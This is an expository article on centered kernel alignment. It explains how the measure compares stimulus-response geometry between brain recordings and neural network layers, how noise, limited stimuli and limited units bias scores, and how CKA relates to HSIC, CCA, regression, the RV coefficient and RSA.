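# Centered kernel alignment and split-half noise ceilings

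## The problem of comparing two sets of responses

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two systems respond to the same set of stimuli. Neuroscientists use it to compare brain areas with each other and with artificial neural networks, and machine learning researchers use it to compare networks, or layers within one network. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 means that both systems arrange the stimuli in the same way. Because brain recordings are noisy, even a perfect model of a brain area scores below 1. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, which is the score a perfect model would be expected to get given the noise.

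### The response matrix

Suppose a monkey looks at 100 images while 200 electrodes record from its visual cortex. A researcher then feeds the same images to an artificial neural network and records the responses of the 4,000 artificial neurons in one layer. Each set of measurements forms a response matrix, a table with one row per image and one column per electrode or artificial neuron. The monkey's matrix is 100 by 200 and the network's is 100 by 4,000.

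Each column holds the responses of one unit, which can be a neuron, an electrode that picks up the activity of nearby neurons, an artificial neuron, or a voxel, the small block of brain tissue that a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner measures as one point. Before comparing the responses, the researcher subtracts each column's mean from that column, so that each entry gives how far a unit's response to an image is above or below that unit's average. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which brought CKA into the study of neural networks, starts from matrices of this form.

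Real datasets resemble this example but are larger. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* (Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi, 2026) describes the THINGS Ventral Stream Spiking Dataset, which recurs in this literature. It contains recordings from about 2,000 channels in two macaques, across three visual areas: V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex; V4, further along; and inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late area that responds to whole objects. The monkeys saw more than 20,000 natural images once each and another 100 images 30 times each.

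### Columns without partners

The columns of the two tables cannot be completely paired one to one, because one table has 200 electrodes and the other has 4,000 artificial neurons. Equal counts would not help much, because the column numbers are arbitrary. Electrode 17 in one monkey sits next to different neurons than electrode 17 in another. In a network, shuffling the units of a layer does not change what the network computes, as long as the connections to the next layer are shuffled to match. Kornblith and colleagues give this symmetry as a reason why a similarity measure should ignore the order of the columns.

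One can still search for each unit's best match in the other system, and some units have a good one. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports the highest absolute correlation between each neuron in one system and any neuron in another. It covers pairs of vision networks, pairs of language models, and the IT cortex of two macaques (58 neurons from one and 110 from the other, recorded on 3,200 natural images). Units that responded more selectively to a single concept tended to have better matches. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter rule and keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's nearest neighbor. Both methods can find units that two systems share, but neither pairs off whole populations, and a score based only on the matched units would leave out the rest.

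Another option is to fit a mapping that predicts each electrode's response as a weighted sum of the responses of all 4,000 artificial neurons. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant way of testing networks against brains. But it needs a lot of data. With 100 images, there are only 100 responses from which to estimate 4,000 weights per electrode, so infinitely many sets of weights can fit equally well. The researcher therefore has to add constraints and test the result on images held back from the fitting. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) says that correspondence mappings in general are hard to establish and usually require a separate experimental dataset.

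### Comparing how each system arranges the stimuli

Comparing the relations between rows, rather than the columns themselves, avoids this problem. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain area's activity as a space with one dimension per neuron, in which each stimulus is a point. They call the pattern of distances between these points the representational geometry. The 100 images form 4,950 pairs, and the monkey's table and the network's table each give one similarity value per pair. The two lists of values have the same length and order, however many units each table has, because both cover the same images.

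A small example shows why this can work when matching fails. System A has two units and system B has three, and both respond to a cat, a dog and a teapot. The columns already have mean zero.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| Teapot | −3 | −3 | 0 | −9 | −9 |

Unit B1 separates the cat from the dog and stays at its average for the teapot, which no unit in system A does. We can measure the similarity of two stimuli by the dot product of their rows, which multiplies each unit's responses to the two stimuli and adds up the products. In system A, cat and dog give 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, while cat and teapot give −9, as do dog and teapot. In system B the same three pairs give 36, −81 and −81. Each dot product in B is nine times the one in A, so the two systems arrange the three stimuli identically apart from overall scale, even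 though no unit in A matches B1.

CKA compares two such tables of dot products. An older, related method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), usually compares tables of dissimilarities instead. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) points out that a distance matrix abstracts from the roles of individual neurons, which makes it comparable across animals and between brains and models. Comparisons of this kind therefore lose information about what any particular neuron does.

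### Who gets compared with whom

Researchers make three main kinds of comparison. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey of the field by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), notes that both systems normally receive the same stimuli in all three.

Researchers may compare neural populations from two brain areas, from the same area in two animals, or from two species. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, compare V1 between two macaques, and do the same for V4 and IT. Researchers can also compare species indirectly, by comparing each one with the same models. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) scores networks trained with five different learning rules against human fMRI and against macaque recordings, then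 checks whether the rules rank in the same order for both species.

Comparing a neural population with a network layer tests the network as a model of the brain. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, for example, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort images into a few broad categories and compared the networks' layers with human and macaque visual cortex. They chose representational similarity analysis (RSA) because voxels, electrodes and network features do not correspond to one another.

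The remaining kind of comparison is between two layers or two whole artificial networks, with no brain data. Kornblith and colleagues developed their use of CKA for this purpose. They asked, among other things, whether networks with the same design learn similar representations when trained from different random weights.

### Signal, noise and repeats

Show a monkey the same image twice and an electrode will give two different numbers. Each presentation of a stimulus is a repeat (many papers call it a trial). The part of the response that recurs whenever the image appears is the signal, and whatever does not recur is the noise. For one unit and one image, on repeat number k:

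response_k = signal + noise_k

Maier and colleagues count as noise the randomness of neurons and of the recording device, as well as ongoing brain activity that the stimulus does not drive. Noise in this sense need not be error, since that activity may matter a good deal to the animal. The equation assumes that the signal stays the same across repeats. They treat this as an idealization, because a change in the subject's internal state may alter the response, although repeated measurements of one subject can come close to it. An artificial network usually has no such noise, because the same image produces the same activations every time unless the network contains a deliberately random step.

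The standard remedy is the trial average, the mean response over all repeats of an image. Averaging preserves the signal while partly cancelling the noise. If the noise is independent across repeats, averaging over n repeats divides its variance by n. Thirty repeats therefore reduce the typical size of the noise by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. Halving the typical size of the noise takes four times as many repeats.

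### Correlation and variance explained

Four quantities come up throughout the literature on noise ceilings. Here, x and y are two lists of responses to the same m stimuli, with means x̄ and ȳ.

Variance measures how widely a list spreads around its mean:

var(x) = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / m

Covariance measures whether two lists rise and fall together:

cov(x, y) = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / m

The Pearson correlation is the covariance with the scale of both lists taken out, so that it runs from −1 to 1:

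r = cov(x, y) / √(var(x) · var(y))

Variance explained is the share of the variance in one list that the best straight-line prediction from the other accounts for:

variance explained = r²

In the toy table, A1 and B1 have variances of about 4.7 and 2.7 and a covariance of about 0.7. Their correlation is 0.19, so each explains less than 4% of the other's variance. A1 and B2 correlate at 0.99, but high correlations are common with only three stimuli. It is useful to check whether a paper reports the correlation or the variance explained, because a correlation of 0.5 can seem high but corresponds to only 25% of the variance.

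Noise lowers both. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, simulated a neuron's responses to 362 stimuli with four repeats each, and compared the trial averages with a model that matched the neuron's true signal perfectly. The model explained 67% of the variance on average. The signal variance was half the noise variance on a single repeat. If the single-repeat noise variance is 1, the signal variance is 0.5, and averaging four repeats reduces the noise variance to 0.25. Signal then makes up 0.5 of the total 0.75, or two thirds. The rest is noise, which a model could match only by luck.

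### Three shortages of data

A similarity score computed from real data depends on both how similar the two systems are and how much of each the researcher measured. Three kinds of data shortage distort the score.

- **Few stimuli.** CKA computed directly from the observed matrices comes out too high, because the comparison of each stimulus with itself makes up a large part of the total and makes even unrelated systems look alike.
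- **Few units.** The score tends to come out too low, because a small sample of units gives a distorted picture of how the whole population arranges the stimuli.
- **Few repeats.** Noise left over in the trial averages blurs the arrangement, which generally pulls the score down even where the underlying signals agree.

The distortions are large. Chun and colleagues split the electrodes within one brain area of one monkey into two sets and compared them. Both sets sample the same population, so the true CKA is 1 on average, but the two commonly used estimators gave values well below 1, and the size of the error depended heavily on the number of electrodes.

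A raw score of 0.4 means very little by itself. By a formula that Chun and colleagues discuss, two tables of random numbers, each with 300 stimuli and 200 units, have a CKA of about 0.4. By another of their formulas, two perfectly aligned populations also score about 0.4 on the version of CKA that corrects for a small number of stimuli, if a researcher records 200 units from each and the responses spread evenly over about 300 independent directions. Noise can also limit a score to 0.4. For a single electrode, a perfect model explains 40% of the variance when the trial average contains 1.5 times as much noise variance as signal variance. A reader who knows only the score cannot distinguish these cases from each other or from two systems that really are moderately similar.

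Not every comparison has all three shortages. A comparison between two network layers is usually short only of stimuli, because the experimenter can read out every unit and has no noise to average away, but can't run every possible natural image through a network. A comparison between a brain area and a layer is also short of units and repeats on the brain's side, and a comparison between two brain areas is short of them on both sides. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) observe in *Centered Kernel Distance* that recording time is limited, so more repeats mean fewer different stimuli. The macaques, for example, saw 100 images 30 times each. The same 3,000 presentations could have covered 3,000 different images, with one noisy response to each.

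## How centered kernel alignment is computed

Linear CKA, the most common version, takes two response matrices, X and Y, for the same m stimuli. In the formulas below, a prime marks the transpose of a matrix.

### Linear CKA step by step

1. Subtract each column's mean from that column, in both matrices.
2. Form the kernel matrices XX′ and YY′. The entry in row i and column j of XX′ is the dot product of X's responses to stimuli i and j, as in the cat, dog and teapot example. Both kernel matrices are m by m.
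3. Multiply the two kernel matrices entry by entry and add up the m² products.
4. Multiply the sum of the squared entries of XX′ by the sum of the squared entries of YY′, take the square root, and divide the total from step 3 by it.

In symbols:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ (XX′)ᵢⱼ (YY′)ᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ (XX′)ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ (YY′)ᵢⱼ² )

The total in step 3 is large when pairs of stimuli with large dot products in one system also have large dot products of the same sign in the other. Step 4 removes the overall scale. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two kernel matrices when each is written as a list of m² numbers. In the cat, dog and teapot example, the two lists differ only by a factor of nine, so CKA is exactly 1.

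In this example, the systems agree only in part. X has two units, Y has one, and there are four stimuli. The columns already have mean zero.

| Stimulus | X1 | X2 | Y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The kernel matrices are:

| | XX′: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | YY′: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
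| **2** | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **3** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **4** | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The four diagonal entries contribute 2 × 1 each, and the four entries of −2 in XX′ are multiplied by entries of −1 in YY′ and contribute 2 each, for a total of 16. The squared entries sum to 32 for XX′ and 16 for YY′, so CKA = 16/√(32 × 16) = 0.707.

### The same number from the units

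The total in step 3 is built from similarities between stimuli, but it also equals a sum over pairs of units. Write xᵢₖ for the response of unit k in X to stimulus i, and yᵢₗ for the response of unit l in Y. Then write out the dot products and change the order of the sums:

Σᵢⱼ (XX′)ᵢⱼ (YY′)ᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ xᵢₖxⱼₖ)(Σₗ yᵢₗyⱼₗ) = Σₖₗ (Σᵢ xᵢₖyᵢₗ)(Σⱼ xⱼₖyⱼₗ) = Σₖₗ (Σᵢ xᵢₖyᵢₗ)²

The last step works because i and j run over the same stimuli, so the two inner sums are the same number. That number is an entry of the matrix Y′X, and the sum of the squared entries of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm, written ‖Y′X‖². The proof is shorter with the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The total in step 3 is trace(XX′YY′), and moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged:

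trace(XX′YY′) = trace(Y′XX′Y) = trace((Y′X)(Y′X)′) = ‖Y′X‖²

Because the columns have mean zero, each inner sum is m times the covariance between a unit in X and a unit in Y. The total is therefore m² times the sum of squared covariances over all such pairs of units. The same identity applies to the denominator, which gives the second form of linear CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

In the example, Y1 has a covariance of 1 with X1 and 0 with X2. The squared covariances add up to 1, and multiplying by 4² gives 16 again.

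With one unit on each side, the formula reduces to the squared Pearson correlation, cov(x, y)² / (var(x) · var(y)). A CKA of 0.25 between two units thus corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5.

CKA can't be negative, because the numerator of the second form is a sum of squares. It is 0 only if every unit in X has zero covariance with every unit in Y. It can't exceed 1, because the first form is a cosine, and CKA equals 1 only when one kernel matrix is a multiple of the other.

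Covariance depends on how strongly a unit responds, so CKA does too. Tripling the first column of X raises its covariance with Y1 from 1 to 3 and changes CKA to 144/(√1312 × 4) = 0.994, although no unit has changed its preferences among the stimuli. Tripling the second column instead lowers CKA to 0.110. Standardizing every column to unit variance before the comparison would undo either change and return CKA to 0.707. The numerator would then add up squared correlations rather than squared covariances. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence*, therefore call it crucial to know how the data were preprocessed.

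Either form can be used, so it is convenient to choose the one with the smaller matrices. For 100 images and 4,000 artificial neurons, XX′ has 10,000 entries and X′X has 16 million. For 20,000 images and 2,000 recording channels, XX′ has 400 million entries and X′X has 4 million.

### HSIC and other kernels

The dot product is one way to measure how similar two response patterns are. More generally, a kernel is a function k that takes two response patterns and returns their similarity, which must equal a dot product in some feature space, possibly an infinite-dimensional one. After choosing a kernel, a researcher can fill the matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) and a matrix L with the corresponding entries for Y.

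A general kernel may not compute features explicitly, which leaves no columns to center. CKA instead centers the kernel matrix K by subtracting the row mean and column mean from each entry, then adding the mean of the whole matrix. The result is HKH, where H is the identity matrix with 1/m subtracted from every entry. For the linear kernel, this equals the kernel matrix computed from X after centering its columns.

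The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the unnormalized agreement between two centered kernel matrices:

HSIC(K, L) = trace(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

For linear kernels, HSIC is the sum of squared covariances, with m − 1 in place of m as the divisor of each covariance. CKA divides it by the geometric mean of each system's HSIC with itself, so the divisor cancels:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

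This estimator of HSIC is biased when there are few stimuli, and a later section deals with the correction.

Leaving out the centering changes the result a good deal. Cristianini and colleagues introduced an uncentered kernel alignment in 2001 to judge whether a kernel suits a prediction task, by comparing it with a kernel built from the correct labels. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) gives a small example where this fails. Some points sit at (−1, 0) with label −1, and the rest sit at (1, 0) with label +1, so the positions predict the labels perfectly. With the kernel x·x′ + 1, where x and x′ are two points, the uncentered alignment is only 0.707 when the two groups are equally large, because the added 1 raises the similarity between every pair of points. Centering removes the constant, and the alignment is then 1 whatever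 the sizes of the two groups. On one of the paper's real datasets, the correlation between a kernel's alignment and its accuracy was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without.

According to Kornblith and colleagues, Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With a sufficiently flexible kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the two sets are independent, but with the linear kernel, a value of zero rules out only a linear relationship. For example, suppose one unit responds to three stimuli with −1, 0 and 1, and a unit in another system responds with the squares of those numbers, 1, 0 and 1. The first response fully determines the second, but their covariance is zero, so their linear CKA is also zero.

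The usual nonlinear choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²) )

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the ordinary distance between the responses to the two stimuli. The similarity is 1 when the responses are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. For the three stimuli above, the median distance is 1 in both systems, and RBF CKA with σ = 1 is 0.26, while linear CKA is 0.

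When the bandwidth σ is much larger than all the distances, the kernel is approximately 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²). After centering, this is proportional to the dot products, so RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. When σ is very small, each stimulus is similar only to itself. Both kernel matrices then approach the identity matrix, and CKA approaches 1 for any two systems that give a different response to every stimulus. Between these extremes, a small bandwidth emphasizes local structure over the global arrangement (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

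Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between stimuli. They then tested how often each measure found the matching layer in another copy of a network, trained from different random weights. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, as did RBF CKA with σ at 0.8 of the median distance. RBF CKA succeeded 99.1% of the time at 0.4, but only 80.6% at 0.2. They found little difference between the kernels in most experiments and used the linear one by default. The rest of this section also uses the linear kernel unless otherwise stated.

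### Changes that leave the score alone

Adding a constant to all of a unit's responses does not change CKA, because centering removes the constant. Multiplying a whole response matrix by a nonzero number does not change it either, because the normalization cancels that number.

Rotating or reflecting the responses also leaves CKA unchanged. Either operation multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QQ′ is the identity, so the new kernel matrix is (XQ)(XQ)′ = XQQ′X′ = XX′. Reordering the units is a special case. In the four-stimulus example, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces X1 and X2 with (X1 + X2)/√2 and (X1 − X2)/√2. Before the rotation, one unit matched Y1 perfectly and the other was uncorrelated with it. Afterwards, both correlate with Y1 at 0.707. CKA is 0.707 in both cases, so the score does not show whether single units match.

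RBF CKA depends only on distances between points, so rotating the data does not change it. Uniform scaling leaves it unchanged only if σ scales by the same factor, as it does under the median rule.

Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA, as the tripled column showed. Such a stretch is an invertible linear map, which means multiplication by a matrix A that has an inverse. These maps can stretch, squeeze and shear the responses, but they lose no information, because multiplying by the inverse recovers the original. The main disagreement in choosing between CKA and its rivals is whether a similarity measure should be sensitive to these maps.

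### Should a linear map change the score?

Kornblith and colleagues proved a limit on any measure that is unaffected by all invertible linear maps. If two response matrices have the same width and each has rank equal to the number of stimuli, the measure must give them the same score against any third system. This rank is possible only when there are at least as many units as stimuli.

The proof constructs a map that turns X into Z. The m rows of X are linearly independent vectors in p dimensions, where p is the number of units. The proof adds p − m rows to X to make an invertible square matrix, and does the same for Z. Multiplying the inverse of the first completed matrix by the second gives an invertible matrix A with XA = Z. Since the measure is unaffected by A, it has the same value for X and Z.

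Centered matrices cannot satisfy the theorem's condition, because making every column sum to zero lowers the highest possible rank to m − 1. The argument still works at that rank, so the problem starts at m − 1 units. In the first section's example, there are 100 images, 200 electrodes and 4,000 artificial neurons. If both centered matrices have rank 99, any list of 100 numbers with mean zero is a weighted sum of the electrodes' responses and also of the artificial neurons' responses. A measure of this kind will then give a perfect score regardless of how the monkey and the network respond to the images.

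Kornblith and colleagues had other reasons to reject this kind of invariance. Some layers have more units than their training set has examples, and it would be odd if comparing them took more data than training them. Training also depends on scale. In a linear network, gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the most variance, so stretching the inputs changes what the network learns first and, if training stops early, the solution it reaches. The scale of a direction also seems to carry information. Networks trained from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions, and distances between their responses are useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one image to another. A measure that ignores scale would give two networks that share only their highest-variance directions the same score as two that share only their lowest-variance directions.

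The case for invariance to invertible linear transformations is that the next layer's weights can undo them. If a layer's responses X feed into the next layer through weights W, replacing X with XA and W with the inverse of A times W gives the next layer exactly the same input. Kornblith and colleagues credit this argument to Raghu and colleagues (2017) and concede that the change does not seem to affect how the network operates.

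For the last layer, a recent theorem strengthens the argument. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, study a family of models that includes the usual language models, which score each possible next word by the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. If two such models have vectors with the same number of dimensions and always give the same probabilities, then an invertible linear map relates their context vectors, provided that the vectors span the whole space. Any such map is possible, because the word vectors can compensate for it. Linear CKA between two models that behave identically can therefore be well below 1, so Nielsen and colleagues insist on a measure that treats linearly related representations as equivalent. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) raises the same problem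 for the cosine similarity between individual vectors.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) cut two image classifiers at the same hidden layer and joined the lower part of one to the upper part of the other with a single trained layer that could apply only a linear map and a constant shift. The combined networks often performed about as well as the originals, and even the worst joint kept 80% of the accuracy. They then joined a network to itself and trained the connecting layer to keep the accuracy while lowering CKA between the responses before and after that layer. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, compared with an average of 0.92 for joints between separately trained networks of a similar design.

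So a lower CKA need not mean that the next layer has lost anything it uses. However, the map in this experiment came from a search for one that would lower the score, so the result does not show that training produces such maps. An argument from function alone would also count against ignoring rotations, because, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out, a trained network does not tolerate arbitrary rotations of its hidden responses unless something downstream adjusts to them.

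Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the difference between linear CKA and canonical correlation analysis in terms of decoding. In their setup, one downstream neuron approximates a target value for each stimulus with a weighted sum of the units in X, and another approximates the same target from Y. The targets are random and uncorrelated across stimuli, and the outputs of the two neurons are compared by how well they agree on average. If large weights are penalized, the normalized agreement is exactly linear CKA. If only large outputs are penalized, it is the mean squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis, which no invertible linear map can change.

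In the first case, information in a faint direction is hard to use because reading it out takes large weights, whereas in the second it is as accessible as any other information. Neither choice, then, seems right for every purpose. A researcher testing whether two language models encode the same information can run them on far more texts than the models have units, and may well prefer invariance. With 100 images and thousands of units, the theorem rules out that option unless the researcher first reduces the number of dimensions or penalizes large weights.

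### CKA in terms of eigenvectors

The difference between CKA and its rivals is easiest to see after splitting each kernel matrix into separate directions. Any kernel matrix can be written as a sum

XX′ = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢuᵢ′

where each eigenvector uᵢ is a list of m numbers, one per stimulus, with length 1, and different eigenvectors are perpendicular. Each one is a pattern across the stimuli that the population expresses. The eigenvalue λᵢ is m times the variance of the responses along that pattern. Write μⱼ and vⱼ for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of YY′. Substituting both sums into trace(XX′YY′) gives

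CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The squared dot product (uᵢ·vⱼ)² measures how much two patterns overlap, from 0 for perpendicular patterns to 1 for identical ones. CKA is thus a sum of these overlaps, each weighted in proportion to the product of the two patterns' variances.

In the four-stimulus example, X has two patterns, each with eigenvalue 4, and Y has only the first of these, also with eigenvalue 4. CKA is 4 × 4 / (√32 × 4) = 0.707. Tripling the first column raises its eigenvalue to 36 but does not change the patterns. In general, if X has k patterns of equal variance and Y has just j of them, also with equal variance, then CKA is √(j/k). CKA is therefore about 0.71 when Y has half of X's patterns and 0.5 when it has a quarter.

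### Canonical correlation analysis and regression

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as highly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller system runs out of dimensions. A common summary is the mean of the squared correlations. In terms of eigenvectors, and if no unit in a system is a weighted sum of its other units, the mean is

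Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (number of units in the smaller system)

This is the CKA formula with a simpler normalization and no eigenvalues in the numerator, so a low-variance pattern counts as much as a high-variance one.

Linear regression lies between the two. Predict every unit in X from all the units in Y, and the share of X's total variance that the prediction explains is

Σᵢⱼ λᵢ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ

It weights the patterns of the predicted system by their variance and ignores the variances of the predictor. Swapping the two systems therefore changes the result, whereas CKA and CCA are symmetric. All the measures can be worked out by hand for the four-stimulus example:

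| Measure | Eigenvalues used as weights | Original | X1 tripled | X2 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | X and Y | 0.707 | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| Regression, predicting X from Y | X only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Regression, predicting Y from X | Y only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CCA gives 1 throughout because the only unit in Y has an exact copy in X. The second unit in X has no counterpart in Y, but this doesn't lower the score because CCA computes only as many correlations as the smaller system has units. CKA is lower in the original data because X's second pattern adds to the denominator without adding to the numerator.

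Several measures fall between CCA and CKA. Singular vector CCA drops the patterns with the least variance in each system and applies CCA to the rest, so its result depends on how many patterns the researcher drops. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, equalize the variances partially, using a parameter that ranges from no equalization to complete equalization of all directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that a penalized version of CCA, with the right normalization, becomes CCA, regression or linear CKA depending on the size of the penalties. They preferred CKA for exploring data because it has no penalty to choose.

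Williams and colleagues raise a separate problem with both CCA and CKA. A distance should obey the triangle inequality, which means that two systems close to a third can't be too far from each other, and many clustering methods rely on this. Defining distance as 1 − CKA violates the inequality. In the example, X has a CKA of 0.707 with each of its two units taken alone, so its distance from each is 0.293. But the two units have a CKA of 0 with each other, so the distance between them is 1, which is more than the sum of their distances to X, 0.586. Using the angle whose cosine is CKA as the distance solves this, because angles between lists of numbers obey the inequality. Here the angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy it.

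### The RV coefficient

Statisticians knew the formula for linear CKA long before it got that name. Escoufier introduced it in the 1970s as the RV coefficient, to generalize the squared correlation from pairs of variables to pairs of tables. In explaining the RV coefficient, Josse and Holmes say that two sets of variables are related if they place the observations in similar positions relative to one another. The same reasoning applies to CKA.

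Food scientists use the RV coefficient to compare, for instance, tasters' descriptions of a set of wines with chemical measurements of the same wines, and ecologists use it too. Josse and Holmes say that the later literature on kernel methods seems to have overlooked this work. Users of linear CKA can apply decades of results on the RV coefficient, including those on its behavior in small samples, without change.

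### Representational similarity analysis

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that linear CKA equals one form of representational similarity analysis (RSA), the older method based on dissimilarities. This form of RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centers both distance matrices by rows and columns, and compares them by their cosine.

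The reason is short. The squared distance between the responses to stimuli i and j is

dᵢⱼ² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

where K is the linear kernel matrix. The first term is the same all along row i and the second is the same all along column j, so centering the rows and columns removes both. What remains is −2 times the centered kernel matrix. The factor of −2 appears in both systems and cancels in the cosine. Josse and Holmes give the same result for the RV coefficient, and Williams notes that mathematicians working on other problems had published essentially identical ones.

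The equivalence also holds for other kernels. For the RBF kernel, the matching dissimilarity is 2 − 2k(xᵢ, xⱼ), which grows with distance and then levels off at 2. Williams connects this to topological RSA, a recent variant that flattens large distances so that the comparison depends more on which stimuli are close neighbors.

Most published RSA does not meet these conditions. The original version, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes it, compares the responses to two stimuli with the Pearson correlation, then compares the resulting tables with Spearman's rank correlation. Many later versions skip the centering. The result can differ greatly from linear CKA even when the distances are squared Euclidean. In the earlier example, one unit responds to three stimuli with −1, 0 and 1, and the other responds with the squares of those values. The squared distances for the three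 pairs of stimuli are 1, 4 and 1 in the first system and 1, 0 and 1 in the second. Linear CKA is 0. The cosine between the uncentered distances is 1/3, which Williams shows is the lowest value possible for three points in a plane. The Pearson correlation between the distances is −1, and so is Spearman's, because the pair that is farthest apart in one system is the closest in the other. The Pearson correlation subtracts the overall mean from the distances, which is not the same as centering the rows and columns.

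## What CKA is used for in networks and brains

Much of the early case for CKA rested on one test of whether a similarity measure could match up the layers of networks with the same design. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls CKA one of the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations.

### The layer-matching test

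Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The copies started from different random weights and learned to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Since the copies share a design, each layer in one copy should be most similar to the corresponding layer in another. For each layer in each copy, the researchers found the most similar layer in every other copy and counted how often it was the corresponding one. Each network has nine layers before its output, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

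They ran the same test on ten Transformers that they had trained to translate English into German. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models. Each network has 12 sublayers, and the stimuli were 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words). The results depend on where in a sublayer the responses are read. The table gives results for two of the four places they tried: after a step that multiplies each unit by its own constant, and after the step that adds a sublayer's input to its output.

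| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, after scaling | Transformer, after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| Singular vector CCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 83.0% | 75.9% |
| Singular vector CCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 86.9% | 84.7% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 88.9% | 87.0% |
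| Linear regression | 45.4% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1% | 96.5% | 98.1% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's responses. On the convolutional networks, it and the other forms of CCA did little better than guessing, or worse. Linear HSIC, which lacks CKA's normalization, also did poorly, because a layer with large responses tends to get a high score whichever layer it is compared with.

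Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, object that the comparison was not quite fair to the alternatives to CKA. Regression and CCA fit weights to the data, and Kornblith and colleagues did not check the fits on held-out images, so overfitting could explain the failures. A regression on p unrelated units over m stimuli explains about p/(m − 1) of a response's variance by chance. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so a layer with 16 channels at full resolution has 16,384 units if each position counts separately. With 50,000 training images, chance would then explain about a third of the variance, and wide layers would seem to match everything well.

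The Transformer results fit this explanation. All the sublayers have the same width, so none gains an advantage from its size, and every measure did much better than guessing. CCA with squared correlations did better than linear CKA at three of the four places. The test is good evidence for CKA when layers are wide and differ in size, but weaker evidence that CKA is better in general. It also assumes that matching layers are the most similar ones, which is plausible for copies of one design but not guaranteed.

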